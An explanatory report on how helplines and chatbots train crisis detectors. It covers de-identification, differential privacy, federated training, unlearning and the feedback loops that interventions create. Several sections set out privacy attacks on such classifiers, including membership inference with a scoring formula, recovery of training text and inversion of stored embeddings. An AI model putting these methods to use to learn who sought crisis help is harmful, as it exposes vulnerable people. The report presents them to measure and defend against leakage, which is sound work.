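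Another option is to replace true details with plausible false ones. In AgentDoxx, this cut the attackers' average success rate from 75% to 34%, and no attacker could name the person in 44 of the 143 transcripts. Some systems still named the right person after detecting the contradictions and treating them as transcription errors.

The harm to a detector depends on which details are changed. Making the nurse a teacher does little harm. But if her brother's death becomes a house move, the transcript loses a reason for concern and is still labelled "high risk", so the detector may learn to treat moving house as a sign of risk. Lim and Kim warn that free rewriting can also distort symptoms, for instance by turning a patient's belief that others are persecuting him into a belief in his own greatness. Their method keeps the order of events and the links between causes and symptoms. Psychiatrists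 diagnosed cases rewritten this way about as accurately as the originals, but the test covered only ten cases and did not assess suicide risk.

A helpline could apply the same idea by changing the brother's death in spring to a sister's death in autumn and moving every other date by the same number of months. Clinicians would then need to relabel a sample of the altered conversations to see whether the labels stayed the same.

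I know of no measurement of what any of these defences costs a crisis detector that reads text.

 

Research on medical text gives only a rough idea of how removing identifiers would affect a crisis detector. *On the Impact of Anonymization on the Performance of Large Language Models* (2026) cites a Swedish study in which replacing identifiers before training left a model's performance almost unchanged, and another study in which the losses varied across five clinical tasks. A helpline could measure the effect by training one detector on the original conversations and another on the altered ones, then comparing their recall on the same unaltered test set.

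Restricted access avoids this loss by leaving the useful details in the text and limiting who can read it. Crisis Text Line uses it alongside redaction, as in its agreement with Gong and colleagues, and Nguyen and colleagues write that even the redacted data is too private to publish. However, other researchers can't check the labels or repeat the results, and small services with too few conversations to train their own detector can't use the data. Restricted access also doesn't help if an engineer recognises a friend or someone steals the archive.

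The defences work best together. A service can replace names with invented ones and remove exact ages, employers and timestamps, which a detector mostly doesn't need. It can then keep mentions of deaths, separations and earlier suicide attempts, and let only a few people read the transcripts. A chatbot company should also forbid its staff from comparing these transcripts with named accounts.

*From Word Sequences to Behavioral Sequences* warns that exact quotations can reveal who wrote them even without a name, so researchers need to be careful with these as well. A relative without access to the archive can still read the published paper. Access rules for transcripts also don't automatically cover the classifier trained on them, which a developer may install on thousands of other machines.

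## What a trained classifier can reveal, and training with less exposure

A helpline's crisis detector can reveal something about the transcripts it was trained on, even if the helpline keeps them on a locked server. The detector often scores those conversations a little more confidently than new ones. Anyone who can send it text and see its scores can look for that difference, and someone with a copy of the detector can do so without the helpline noticing.

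### Membership inference

In membership inference, an attacker who already has a text tries to find out whether a model was trained on it. For example, a man might find some despairing paragraphs on his wife's laptop and wonder whether she sent them to anyone. If he can show that a helpline trained its detector on them, he knows that she contacted the helpline.

Every conversation in a helpline's archive comes from someone who sought help there, so learning that a person's conversation was in the training set reveals that they sought help. *Exploring Membership Inference Vulnerabilities in Clinical Large Language Models* (2025) makes the same point about models trained on patient records. Membership reveals less when a chatbot company also trains its detector on ordinary chats, and it would hardly matter for many classifiers, such as one trained on restaurant reviews.

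The simplest attack checks how much probability the detector gives to the correct label. This works badly, because any decent detector is confident about an explicit message, whether or not it was in the training data. A better attack compares the detector with a reference classifier that someone trained on similar conversations without this one:

membership score = log *f*(*x*)ᵧ − log *f*ref(*x*)ᵧ

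Here *f*(*x*)ᵧ is the probability the detector gives to the correct label *y* for text *x*, and *f*ref(*x*)ᵧ is the reference classifier's probability. If the detector gives the wife's paragraphs 0.95 and the reference gives them 0.60, the score is 0.46, which suggests the detector was trained on them. An explicit message that gets 0.99 from the detector and 0.98 from the reference scores only 0.01.

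In *Boundary-targeted Membership Inference Attacks on Safety Classifiers*, Hughes, Jha and colleagues (2026) tried such attacks on a classifier that separates emotional support and therapy conversations from ordinary chatbot use. They identified 19% of the distress conversations in its training data at a false positive rate of 5%, whereas guessing would have found 5%. They describe this as 3.5 times better than existing methods, but in their results a standard attack found 18.9% on one version of the classifier, so it is unclear how much their method added.

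How much an attacker learns from a positive result depends on how many of the texts he tests were in the training data. If he tests 1,000 texts and 500 were in the training data, he gets 95 correct matches and 25 false ones. If only ten were, he gets about two correct matches and 50 false ones. The man with the laptop has one text and no particular reason to suspect this helpline, so a positive result should barely change his mind, though he may give it more weight than it deserves.

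Hughes and colleagues added a way to choose targets, using a separate classifier to find the texts that are hardest to label. On posts from a depression forum and other health forums, the standard attack had an AUC of 0.61 to 0.65, but it reached 0.87 on the hardest posts. The 0.87 figure comes from only 20 posts for each label. If the pattern holds for crisis detectors, the most exposed people would include those who only hint at a crisis, whom detectors already tend to miss.

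Developers often copy rare crisis conversations to balance their data, which also increases the risk. When Hughes and colleagues included each text four times, the attack's AUC on the hardest texts rose by 0.14 on average. Adding paraphrases instead of exact copies lowered the AUC by 0.10 and still made the classifier more accurate than before. Small models also leak a little. In *Empirical Evaluation of Membership Inference Attacks on NLP Text Classifiers*, Novak and Abusaqer (2026) attacked a logistic regression on word frequencies, the same kind of model as Cerebral's detector. Their simple attack had an AUC of 0.58, not far above chance.

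The distress conversations in the Hughes study came from crowd workers and synthetic therapy sessions, and the training sets were small. A commercial detector trained on far more data may behave differently. It also usually shows users much less. Someone chatting with Claude sees only whether a banner appears, while these attacks used the exact probabilities. A company that has to release scores can add a little random noise to them. In the study, this lowered the attack's AUC by 2 to 5 points and the classifier's accuracy by less than one point. But the noise doesn't protect against someone who has the model itself and can leave the noise out.

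A woman who had switched off training could also use the method to test whether the company had trained on her chat anyway. With a 5% false positive rate, a positive result would be poor evidence about a single conversation, though it might justify asking questions.

### Extracting text

Extraction goes further than membership inference because the attacker recovers words he did not already have. The risk depends heavily on whether the model generates text. A model that does has learned to predict the next word, so it may complete a sentence with a phone number from its training data.

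Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026), in *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, inserted email addresses and phone numbers into the training data of four small language models. They gave each model the words that came before a detail and checked whether it produced the detail. Gemma-2-2B, which leaked the most, produced 47% of the details that had appeared five times and 88% of those that had appeared ten times. In a follow-up test, it produced none of 50 details that had appeared once. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) tested real text and recovered between 1.9% and 6.5% of passages sampled from a collection of company emails, depending on the model.

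A crisis detector that returns only a score cannot output a phone number, so an attacker who knows part of a training text has to guess the missing word and see how the score changes. Elmahdy, Inan and Sim (2022) showed in *Privacy Leakage in Text Classification* that this can work under favourable conditions. They trained a classifier to tell which of 100 Reddit forums a comment came from, and inserted one sequence of ten random words into the training data 100 times. Given the first nine words and the forum, they tried some 17,000 possible last words and ranked them by score. The right word was among the top 100 guesses in nine of ten training runs. When the sequence had been inserted only ten times, this happened in one run of ten, and the method never recovered three missing words.

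Having the model's weights helps somewhat. *Deconstructing Classifiers* (Elmahdy and Salem, 2023) replaced the classifier's final layer with the text-predicting layer of the model it was built on to suggest likely words. This shortened the list of guesses, but for a sentence that had appeared five times, the right word still usually ranked in the hundreds or lower. *Text Revealer* (Zhang, Hidano and Koushanfar, 2022) reported reconstructing whole private texts from classifiers. Its method starts with fluent text from GPT-2 and adjusts it until the classifier responds strongly, so some of the output comes from GPT-2.

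The two kinds of model are harder to separate when developers turn a large language model into a classifier, because it may still be able to generate text. In *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues (2026) trained a model to sort invented financial documents into categories, then asked it to continue passages that led up to people's names. It produced 3,601 correct names, but it had produced 3,402 before it was trained on the documents, because most of the names could be guessed from the context.

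Judging by the measured rates, a score-only detector seems much safer than a model that drafts replies, particularly for a conversation that appears only once in the training data. Membership inference is the more realistic threat to the detector.

### Text stored as numbers

Many detectors first turn a message into an embedding, a list of perhaps a thousand numbers that represents its meaning. A service may keep the embeddings after deleting the messages so that it can retrain a detector later. It may assume that nobody can read the embeddings.

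That assumption is wrong for short texts. Elaasar and Lopes (2026), in *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, trained one model to guess a text from its embedding and another to improve the guess. The second model embeds the guess, compares the result with the original embedding and revises the guess, up to five times. They recovered 47.4% of short health questions and 24.5% of general requests exactly, ignoring capital letters and spacing, from the embeddings of a commercial OpenAI model.

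The texts were 60 to 80 characters long, about the length of a brief text message. Many of the health questions probably followed stock patterns, which would make them easier to guess than a message about someone's own life. But an earlier version of the method recovered 92% of passages up to about 25 words long in its best test. Training the two models took about 60 hours on five graphics cards, and *ALGEN* (2025) describes an attack that needs only a few leaked examples. A helpline should therefore protect stored embeddings as strictly as the messages themselves, and delete both when a texter asks.

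### Differential privacy

Defences like noisy scores work against particular attacks. Differential privacy instead limits what any attack can learn about one record from the finished model. A training method *M* satisfies it if

Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^ε · Pr[*M*(*D*′) ∈ *S*] + δ

Pr means probability. The result of training is random because the method adds noise, so training twice on the same data gives two different models. *D* is the training data, and *D*′ is the same data with one record added or removed. *S* is any set of possible results, such as all the models that would give a particular message a score above 0.9. ε (epsilon) sets how far the two probabilities may differ, and a smaller ε means stronger privacy. The constant e is about 2.718. The last term, δ (delta), is a small allowance for exceptions, often 1 in 100,000. The inequality must hold for every *S* and every such pair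 of datasets, in either order.

The formula limits how well membership inference can work. Let *S* be the set of models for which an attack classifies a given record as training data. The left side is then the attack's hit rate, and the probability on the right is its false positive rate. With ε = 1 and a false positive rate of 5%, the hit rate can be at most about 2.72 × 5%, or 13.6%. With ε = 5, a common choice in experiments, e^ε is about 148 and the limit is above 700%, so it doesn't constrain the hit rate.

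Developers usually achieve differential privacy by changing how the model learns from each batch of examples. Each example has a gradient, a list of numbers giving the direction and size of the change it would make to the weights. The program first clips the gradient, which means shrinking it if its length exceeds a fixed maximum *C*:

clipped gradient = *g* × min(1, *C* / ‖*g*‖)

It then adds up the clipped gradients in the batch, adds random noise in proportion to *C*, and updates the weights. Clipping limits how much any single conversation can change the model, and the noise hides the change that remains. Each update adds to the privacy loss, so the program keeps a running total to find ε for the whole training run.

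Noor and colleagues tested both parts on their language models. The table shows how many details they extracted after ten repetitions, and the models' accuracy at judging whether one sentence follows from another.

| Training | Gemma-2-2B: extracted | Gemma-2-2B: accuracy | Llama-3.2-1B: extracted | Llama-3.2-1B: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 88% | 86.5% | 64% | 78.8% |
| Clipping only | 41% | 86.3% | near 0% | 80.7% |
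| Clipping and noise, ε = 5 | 0% | 73.8% | 0% | 47.4% |

Clipping alone barely reduced accuracy, but it was unreliable, and a third model leaked more with clipping than without it after 50 repetitions. When noise was added as well, all 9,600 extraction attempts across the four models failed. This is much better protection than ε = 5 guarantees, though a stronger attack might succeed. The loss of accuracy was severe for some models. Llama scored 47.4%, which is not far above guessing on a task with three possible answers.

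Szep and colleagues found a gentler trade-off when they trained a model on German hospital discharge notes. In their stronger attack, which supplies the first letter of each name, the model produced an average of 46 names after ordinary training and 27 after differentially private training. It had produced 25 before it saw the notes, so private training prevented most of the leakage that ordinary training added, with little loss of quality. Szep and colleagues describe the reduction as only about 40% because they don't subtract those 25 names. The same method made no difference on a model eight times as large.

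#### One message or one person

The formula protects one record, and the developer decides what counts as a record. If each message is a record, a woman who sent ten messages gets much weaker protection than someone who sent one, because removing her from the data means removing all ten. A guarantee of ε = 1 for each message can weaken to ε = 10 for her, which raises the bound e^ε from about 2.7 to about 22,000.

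To protect everything a texter wrote, rather than each message separately, the training program has to clip the combined effect of all her messages. That requires more noise or gives her messages less influence. It also requires a record of which messages are hers, which an anonymous helpline may not have. Szep and colleagues could not explore this kind of protection because their data did not group records by patient. Even this protection does not cover what the texter's sister writes about her from another phone.

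#### Why rare cases suffer most

The noise is the same size whether a class is common or rare, so it can obscure what the model would learn from the rare one. Suppose five conversations in a batch of 1,000 are from people in crisis. With *C* set to 1, the ordinary conversations can together push the weights by up to 995, and the crisis conversations by up to 5. If the noise is typically around 5, it hardly affects what the model learns from the ordinary conversations, but it can cancel out everything the crisis conversations contribute. Clipping may make this worse, since it shrinks large gradients the most, and rare cases tend to have large gradients because the model often gets them wrong.

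Counting each crisis conversation ten times would strengthen the signal, but it would let each one change the model ten times as much, so the developer would need more noise to hide that conversation's influence. More crisis conversations and larger batches both help. A developer who uses differential privacy should at least report recall as well as overall accuracy.

Rare cases also need the most protection. *Towards Privacy-aware Mental Health AI Models* (Mandal, Chakraborty and Gurevych, 2025) cites research in which models leaked more about infrequent training examples, and points out that small mental health datasets contain many of these.

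### Federated training

Few helplines have enough conversations to train a classifier alone, and most would hesitate to share them. In federated training, each service trains a copy of the model on its own machines and sends back only the changes to the weights. A central server averages these changes, counting those from services with more data more heavily, and sends out the updated model for another round.

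*Towards Privacy-Preserving Mental Health Support with Large Language Models* (Xue, Tu and colleagues, 2026) simulated this for a counselling chatbot. With one participant, an automated judge gave the chatbot's answers an average score of 1.99 out of 2.25. The average was 2.06 with six participants whose conversations covered the same theme, and 2.13 with six different themes. Variety seemed to help more than volume, which is encouraging for small helplines that serve different groups. But these scores are for chatbot replies. With a detector, averaging the helplines' models would also mix different definitions of a crisis if one helpline labelled every suicidal thought as a crisis and another labelled only cases that led to an ambulance call.

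Federated training can also leak information in two ways. Services send updates computed from gradients, and *Uncovering Gradient Inversion Risks in Practical Language Model Training* (2025) reviews attacks that reconstruct training text from gradients. The finished model can leak too, because it has learned from everyone's conversations. Xue and colleagues measured a membership inference AUC of 0.737 for a federated model without added noise. Clipping and noise at their strictest setting, ε = 1, lowered it only to 0.725. Helplines benefit from not having to pool their transcripts, but they should treat the resulting model as sensitive.

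### Synthetic conversations

Developers can also avoid training on anyone's actual words by having language models write the conversations. Xue and colleagues built their 5,700 training dialogues this way. One model wrote the messages of the person seeking help and another wrote the counsellor's replies, which other models criticised and corrected. Psychology postgraduates rated the dialogues about as highly as the best existing collections.

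These dialogues were still based on real people. The team collected about 11,000 descriptions of personal problems from two Chinese counselling websites, and a language model condensed each into a character, a situation and a request. A synthetic conversation can therefore repeat someone's unusual circumstances in new words, and a relative might recognise that person, just as they might from a transcript with the names removed. The membership test above started from the synthetic dialogues, so it did not measure whether the original posts could be recognised.

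Leakage could be worse if a developer trains the generator on helpline transcripts. Because the generator writes text, Noor and colleagues' extraction rates then become relevant. Training it with differential privacy would extend the privacy guarantee to everything it writes and to any detector trained on that text. But the generator may then fail to learn the rare conversations the developer wanted it for.

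Evidence that synthetic text improves detection is limited. Mandal and colleagues cite a study in which adding invented interviews to real ones improved the diagnosis of post-traumatic stress disorder, which supports using synthetic text as a supplement. Gong and colleagues found that synthetic grief conversations differed from real ones in their fine detail, which is a reason not to rely on synthetic text alone. A sensible compromise is to keep a small set of real crisis conversations and add paraphrases of them, which improved both accuracy and privacy in the Hughes study.

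### Withdrawing a conversation

When a texter asks Crisis Text Line to delete her conversation, the helpline can remove the transcript, but that doesn't change a detector already trained on it. Her words, like everyone else's, slightly changed many of the detector's weights, so they aren't stored in one place inside it.

The surest remedy is to delete the conversation from the training set and retrain the detector from scratch. Retraining the largest language models is extremely expensive, but crisis detectors are often small. Each classifier in the Hughes study took between eight minutes and ten hours to train on one graphics card. A helpline could collect withdrawal requests and retrain every month or so, then replace the old version wherever it was installed.

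Finding her conversation may be harder. If the helpline deleted the link to her phone number before training, it may not know which record is hers. A separate, locked list linking people to training records would solve this, but it would keep the link that de-identification was meant to remove. The helpline would also have to look for embeddings, paraphrases and synthetic dialogues made from her text.

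Machine unlearning adjusts a finished model, instead of retraining it, to try to make it behave as if it had never seen certain data. Szep and colleagues tested a method that makes selected names less likely to appear in a model's output. On their small model, it lowered the average number of leaked names from 46 to 29, with a small loss of quality. On a model eight times as large, the average rose from 48 to 51. They deliberately tested names that the method had not targeted, so the results show whether unlearning reduces leakage in general, not whether it removes the conversation of a particular texter who withdraws.

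The helpline would find it difficult to give her that assurance. It could run a membership test on her conversation after unlearning, but it would have to keep the text a little longer to do so. Even a reassuring result would not be conclusive. Noor and colleagues found that one membership test was barely better than chance at predicting which details they could extract, with an AUC of 0.54. Retraining is easier to trust because the new model was never trained on her words. Differential privacy offers a similar assurance in advance, since a model trained with a small ε for each person would have been almost as likely to turn out the same without her data.

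Regulators have ordered companies to delete trained models as well as data. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission required the photo app company Everalbum to delete face recognition models it had developed with users' photos. In 2022 it required WW, formerly Weight Watchers, to destroy algorithms built with data that one of its apps had collected from children without their parents' permission. The European Data Protection Board said in a 2024 opinion that data protection authorities could order the deletion of a model trained on unlawfully processed data. These powers apply when a company obtained or used the data illegally. A texter who agreed to the use of her data and later changed her mind would have a much weaker claim to have the model deleted.

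A helpline that shares data can set stricter terms in its contract. When Crisis Text Line asked Loris to "delete the data it has received", its announcement did not mention any models or software Loris had developed from the conversations. Deleting the transcripts would not have changed any model Loris had already trained on them.

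## How a classifier's interventions change the data that follow

A crisis detector changes the conversations that developers will use to train its successor, through three feedback loops. In the outcome loop, someone who is shown a helpline number may call it and get through the night, and the records then show no suicide attempt. In the collection loop, staff may label a conversation because the detector flagged it, and never open a similar one that it missed. In the behaviour loop, someone who was shown the number may write more guardedly next time. The loops often occur together, but they need different remedies.

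### The outcome loop

In an invented example, a helpline finds that 10% of people who mention a warning sign attempt suicide within six months. It starts phoning everyone whose predicted risk is above 7%, and the calls halve the risk. A year later it retrains its model on the new records, in which 5% of people who mentioned the sign made an attempt. The new model predicts a 5% risk for them, so the helpline stops calling them, and their risk returns to 10%.

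| Year | Model's estimate | Calls | Attempts per 1,000 people with the sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | Yes | 50 |
| 2 | 5% | No | 100 |
| 3 | 10% | Yes | 50 |
| 4 | 5% | No | 100 |

Every model in the table correctly describes the previous year's records, but the helpline needs to know how much risk people would face if it didn't call them. The records show that risk only if the helpline made no calls that year.

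Liley, Emerson and colleagues (2021), in *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias*, worked out what happens when an organisation keeps retraining like this. Let ρ₀ be the first score, fitted before anyone acted on it, and ρₑ the score after *e* rounds of retraining. Then

ρₑ(*x*) = *h*(ρₑ₋₁(*x*))

Here *x* is the information the model has about a person, and *h*(*z*) is the share of people with the same *x* who come to harm when staff respond to a score of *z*. A higher score brings more help, so *h* falls as *z* rises, and exactly one score equals the share harmed when staff respond to it. If *h* falls gently enough, successive scores approach that value, alternating above and below it. If the slope of *h* there is −1 or steeper, the scores eventually alternate between two values. The theorem assumes that help increases smoothly with the score. A threshold switches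 help on all at once, so the scores in the table never settle.

A risk score that settles as the model is updated can still be harmful. *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) describes a patient whose risk is 50% without treatment and 10% with it, and who gets more treatment the higher the score. The score might settle at around 30%. It would be accurate, because the partial treatment it prompts leaves the risk at 30%, but the patient needed full treatment.

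Suppose people who score 50% receive the full treatment and those who score lower receive proportionally less. Their risk is then 50% minus 0.8 times the score. Successive models give scores of 50%, 10%, 42%, 16% and 37%, and the scores eventually settle at 28%.

Successful help also makes a detector look worse. In year 1 the helpline calls people with a predicted risk of 10%, and only 5% of them make an attempt, so the alerts seem half as precise as they should be. Liley and colleagues prove that measured performance can fall even while the method of fitting the model improves, and warn that an organisation might therefore reject a better model.

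#### Performative prediction

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, gave the general problem its name. A prediction is performative if acting on it changes the outcome. Let θ stand for a model's settings and *D*(θ) for the distribution of the data that appear once the model is in use. The performative risk is the model's average error on those data:

PR(θ) = E[ℓ(*z*; θ)], with *z* drawn from *D*(θ)

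Here ℓ is the error on one case *z*. A model is performatively stable if retraining on the data it produces gives the same model. Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges to a stable model if the error measure is smooth and strongly convex and the data change only slightly when the model changes. If any of these conditions fails, retraining may never converge. A model with the lowest possible performative risk predicts well but may not reduce suicide attempts, which is a helpline's goal.

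A prediction can also cause the outcome it predicts. Fybish and Susnjak (2025), in *When Predictions Shape Reality*, give the example of a model that predicts a patient's death, after which doctors withdraw treatment and the patient dies. Similarly, if a crisis detector's alert led to a frightening police visit that left the person worse off, the records would seem to confirm the alert.

Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, offers a more hopeful result. Suppose that the average outcome is a part *s* that the model cannot influence, plus β times the model's latest prediction *f*. Retraining with a penalty δ on large predictions gives

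*f*new = (*s* + β*f*old) / (1 + δ)

If the absolute value of β is less than 1 + δ, the predictions settle at *s* / (1 + δ − β). In the patient example, *s* = 50%, β = −0.8 and there is no penalty, so the formula again gives 28%. A large enough penalty makes the predictions settle no matter how strong the effect of the interventions is.

The settled scores are too low, but if help works equally well for everyone, they are all too low by the same factor. A helpline that uses them only to sort its queue would still answer people in the right order. In practice, help works better for some people than for others. A second patient might have a 40% risk with or without treatment. That patient's score would stay at 40%, above the first patient's 28%, so help would go first to someone whose risk it can't reduce.

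Hardt also shows how to work backwards from three successive models to the untreated risk. The first patient's score fell by 40 points and then rose by 32, so β is 32 / −40, or −0.8. The untreated risk is then 10% + 0.8 × 50%, or 50%. This works only if help increases in proportion to the score and nothing else changes between models.

#### Which labels it affects

The outcome loop applies fully to labels based on later events, such as an attempt, a death or an ambulance call, but it hardly affects labels that describe what a text says. A message that expresses suicidal thoughts still expresses them after someone has helped its author. Most crisis detectors learn from expressed thoughts or assessed risk, so this loop is not their main problem.

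Interventions can affect both the labels and which messages get labelled. Whether a chat with the Dutch helpline 113 counts as "improved" depends partly on how well the counsellor helped. At Cerebral, the team used a log of past crises to find messages for labelling, and a patient whom an alert helped early might never enter that log.

### The collection loop

Labelling the text itself largely avoids the outcome loop, but someone still has to choose which texts to label. *Iterative Large Language Model–Guided Sampling and Expert-Annotated Benchmark Corpus* describes a system for finding harmful suicide content online that sends moderators only what its model has classed as illegal, harmful or potentially harmful. This is sensible because most online content has nothing to do with suicide, and reading it all would exhaust the moderators. But nobody then corrects the model when it wrongly classes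 something as harmless. Anthropic's exception for flagged conversations has the same gap.

In a hypothetical example, 100 of 10,000 conversations involve a crisis. Of the people in crisis, 60 say outright that they are suicidal and 40 joke about it. Staff label only the conversations that the detector flags.

| | Crises | Flagged and labelled | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Said outright | 60 | 54 | 6 |
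| Turned into a joke | 40 | 8 | 32 |
| Total | 100 | 62 | 38 |

Crises expressed as jokes make up 40% of all crises but only 13% of those that staff see. If the service tests its detector on the labelled conversations, it will measure recall as 100%, because that set includes only crises the detector flagged, but true recall is 62%. The service can still measure precision correctly, since precision depends only on flagged conversations.

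The bias gets worse if the developer assumes that unflagged conversations are harmless. In that case, 32 of the 40 crises expressed as jokes enter the training set with the label "absent", and the next detector learns that such jokes usually don't indicate a crisis. It then flags fewer of these crises, so more of them are mislabeled in the next training set.

Researchers use the term "selective labels" for cases where an earlier decision determines which examples get a label. A cardiology study shows how this can mislead a model. In *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026) trained three models to predict from an ECG, a recording of the heart's electrical activity, which patients would have a stent or bypass operation. Only patients whom doctors had sent for an invasive test had this label. The models' AUC was 0.74 to 0.77 among tested patients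 but 0.38 to 0.48 among untested patients, worse than guessing.

For the untested patients, the researchers had to use deaths and other major heart events within 30 days as a substitute label. That might explain part of the drop, but it can't explain all of it, because models trained on types of heart attack that show up clearly on an ECG still reached 0.68 to 0.71 with untested patients. Schubert and colleagues think the drop comes from how doctors choose patients for the test. Doctors send someone with a normal-looking ECG only if something else worries them, such as the symptoms or a blood test. Among tested patients, a normal-looking ECG can therefore go with disease, and a model can learn to treat it as a sign of disease.

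The same thing could happen at a helpline. Suppose that 10,000 calm-sounding chats include 200 from people in danger. Staff review 100 of those 200 because they know of an earlier suicide attempt or a relative has called. They also review 98 of the other 9,800 as routine checks. About half of the reviewed calm chats then come from people in danger, compared with about 1% of the unreviewed ones. If 40% of the reviewed desperate-sounding chats come from people in danger, a model trained on reviewed chats will rate calm chats as more likely than desperate-sounding ones to come from someone in danger.

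Missing labels can also make a good model look bad. *Avoiding Biased Clinical Machine Learning Model Performance Estimates* (2022) found in simulations that monitoring a model only on labelled cases made it appear up to 20% worse at telling cases apart. The paper suggests that this might lead a team to scrap the model by mistake.

A service can't find the problem by watching how often its detector fires, because a missed crisis looks like ordinary traffic. Sandoval and Topcu (2026), in *Regime-Conditional Verification*, tried to address this with small add-on models that use a safety classifier's internal numbers to estimate how likely each verdict is to be wrong. On classifiers for general harmful content, these caught 29% to 81% of the unsafe items the classifiers had passed.

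They also raised an alarm in every test where a new kind of harmful content entered the traffic, but in the median test, that content already made up 11.5% of the traffic by then. Crises on a chatbot are far rarer. OpenAI estimates that they involve about 0.15% of weekly users, so a new way of hinting at suicide would probably never reach the level at which the alarm went off.

### The behaviour loop

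People also adjust what they say based on what they think will happen next. Most of the evidence is about what people tell clinicians. In *Assessment of Patient Nondisclosures to Clinicians of Experiencing Imminent Threats*, 37% to 38% of survey participants who had experienced suicidality had kept it from their clinician. *Non-disclosing youth* found that 25.9% of the young people surveyed gave doubts about confidentiality as a reason for not telling a mental health professional. *When the clinician becomes the manager* cites a study of therapy clients in which 70% of those who hid suicidal thoughts feared practical consequences, mainly being forced into hospital. Nearly half said they would be more open if that threat were smaller.

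In *Exploring Barriers to Crisis Support*, some young adults kept quiet because they were unsure what a clinician would have to report, including one who was studying away from home and didn't know the local reporting laws. *Why People Conceal Mental Health Problems*, a study of TikTok posts, found that the wish to avoid hospital was the most prominent reason for not disclosing. Some people who had gone to hospital after being honest seemed to regret their honesty. The study suggests that clinicians and patients should agree before a crisis on when hospital would be necessary.

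These figures don't apply directly to chatbots, whose interventions are mostly much milder. A banner can't put anyone in hospital, though an alert to a parent or trusted contact is closer to what people in these studies feared. None of the studies measured whether a banner, a changed reply or the possibility of an alert makes users say less. A calm reply might even encourage someone to say more.

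Interventions also change the rest of the conversation. Since January 2026, California has required companion chatbots to refer users who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services. *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (2026) reports that only a minority of people call a crisis line shown to them in an online search about suicide, and that current laws do not specify what a chatbot should do when someone declines a referral. Many users will therefore keep writing after the referral. If the chatbot repeats it in every reply, they may drop the subject, and a labeller could mistake that for recovery.

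Some people will try to influence the score. Researchers call this strategic classification, and Perdomo and colleagues treat it as a special case of performative prediction. Fybish and Susnjak imagine a hospital patient who exaggerates symptoms to qualify for follow-up care. A texter who learns that a helpline answers the highest-scoring people first has a similar reason to exaggerate. A chatbot user who dislikes the banner has a reason to understate their distress.

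In the example with 100 crises, suppose that 20 of the 60 people who spoke outright start joking instead. The detector still finds 90% of the direct statements and 20% of the jokes, so it now finds 48 crises instead of 62. The company's count has fallen by more than a fifth although nobody is safer, and the company might conclude that its interventions are working.

### Counsellor prompts and safety summaries

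Crisis Text Line has used its data to suggest questions to counsellors. In a 2015 talk that Eysenbach quotes, its co-founder Nancy Lublin said that certain combinations of words were a 99% match for a particular problem. When a texter used them, a pop-up showed the counsellor the match and suggested questions, or listed three nearby drug clinics.

Such prompts probably help texters, but they also affect the labels, because people may mention a problem only when someone asks. In an invented example, there are two groups of 1,000 texters, and 200 people in each group self-harm. The first group uses words that trigger the prompt, so counsellors ask 90% of them about self-harm. They ask only 30% of the second group. If people disclose self-harm only when asked, counsellors will record 180 cases in the first group and 60 in the second. A model trained on these records will learn that the first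 group's words triple the risk of self-harm, even though both groups self-harm at the same rate.

If the helpline then recalculates how well those words match the problem, the prompt will have produced part of the match. A model that reads whole transcripts could also learn to recognise the suggested question. Developers can avoid that by training only on messages sent before the prompt. They should also treat a problem that nobody asked about as unknown rather than absent. But then the usable labels come mostly from people who triggered the prompt, so counsellors would need to ask a random selection of other texters about the problem too.

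OpenAI's safety summaries carry a judgement from one ChatGPT conversation into later ones. A model trained for safety reasoning writes the summaries, which cover suicide, self-harm and harm to others. ChatGPT can use them when a serious safety concern arises.

In more than 4,000 evaluations, the summaries averaged 4.93 out of 5 for safety relevance and 4.34 for factuality. OpenAI also tested ChatGPT's replies in simulated high-risk conversations.

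| Improvement in safe responses | Suicide and self-harm | Harm to others |
|---|---|---|
| Long single chats | 50% | 16% |
| Across several chats (GPT-5.5 Instant) | 39% | 52% |

OpenAI did not publish the starting rates, so a 50% improvement could mean a rise from 20% to 30% or from 60% to 90%. In ordinary chats, users had no meaningful preference between replies with and without the summaries.

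The factuality score matters most for the feedback loop, because a false note can affect several later chats. If every score were either 5 or 1, an average of 4.34 would mean that about one in six was a 1. Small errors in many summaries would produce the same average but do less harm.

Suppose a novelist asks ChatGPT about a character's suicide, and the summary wrongly records that she is suicidal herself. Days later she writes that she is exhausted and wants to stop. She means the novel, but ChatGPT responds with concern and a helpline number, and she spends three messages explaining herself. The second chat therefore contains a lot of talk about suicide. If a labeller reads it together with the summary, one mistake can produce two crisis labels that look like independent evidence. Labellers should judge the second chat without the summary, and the training record should note that ChatGPT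 used one. In its announcement, OpenAI did not say whether it trains detectors on chats that a summary has influenced.

### Logging and random review

The easiest remedy is to log every intervention, including the score and threshold at the time, whether a banner appeared, whether the chatbot switched models, what prompt a counsellor saw, and whether anyone phoned. Without such a log, developers can't tell which conversations the detector has influenced.

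Chatbot companies can log their classifiers' interventions more easily than hospitals can, because software carries out most of them. Chislett, Aslett and colleagues point out in *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* (2024) that nobody can specify exactly how far a risk score influenced a surgeon's decision to operate. Helplines have a similar problem, since a counsellor may respond to a high score only by being more patient. The log is also a list of people the service thought might be suicidal, so it needs at least as much protection as the transcripts.

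A log doesn't show missed crises, so someone has to review a random sample of unflagged conversations to find them. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI chose texts to label for its moderation system. It chose some at random, some because the model gave them high scores, and some because their scores were close to 0.5, where the model was least certain.

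In a comparison, 0.09% of purely random samples involved self-harm, while 1.85% of those the combined method chose did. At these rates, finding 100 examples would take about 111,000 random texts or 5,400 selected ones. The combined method also improved the classifier faster.

However, two of its three parts rely on the model's own score. A crisis that scores near zero can enter only through the random part, so a developer who drops that part to save money restores the collection loop. Xin, Cai and colleagues (2026) ran into the same limit in *DriftGuard* with a detector of abusive comments. When they retrained it mainly on likely misses and other difficult cases, its recall on one dataset rose from 71% to 85%. But they identified the likely misses using labels already in the dataset, and they note that a live service may not have them.

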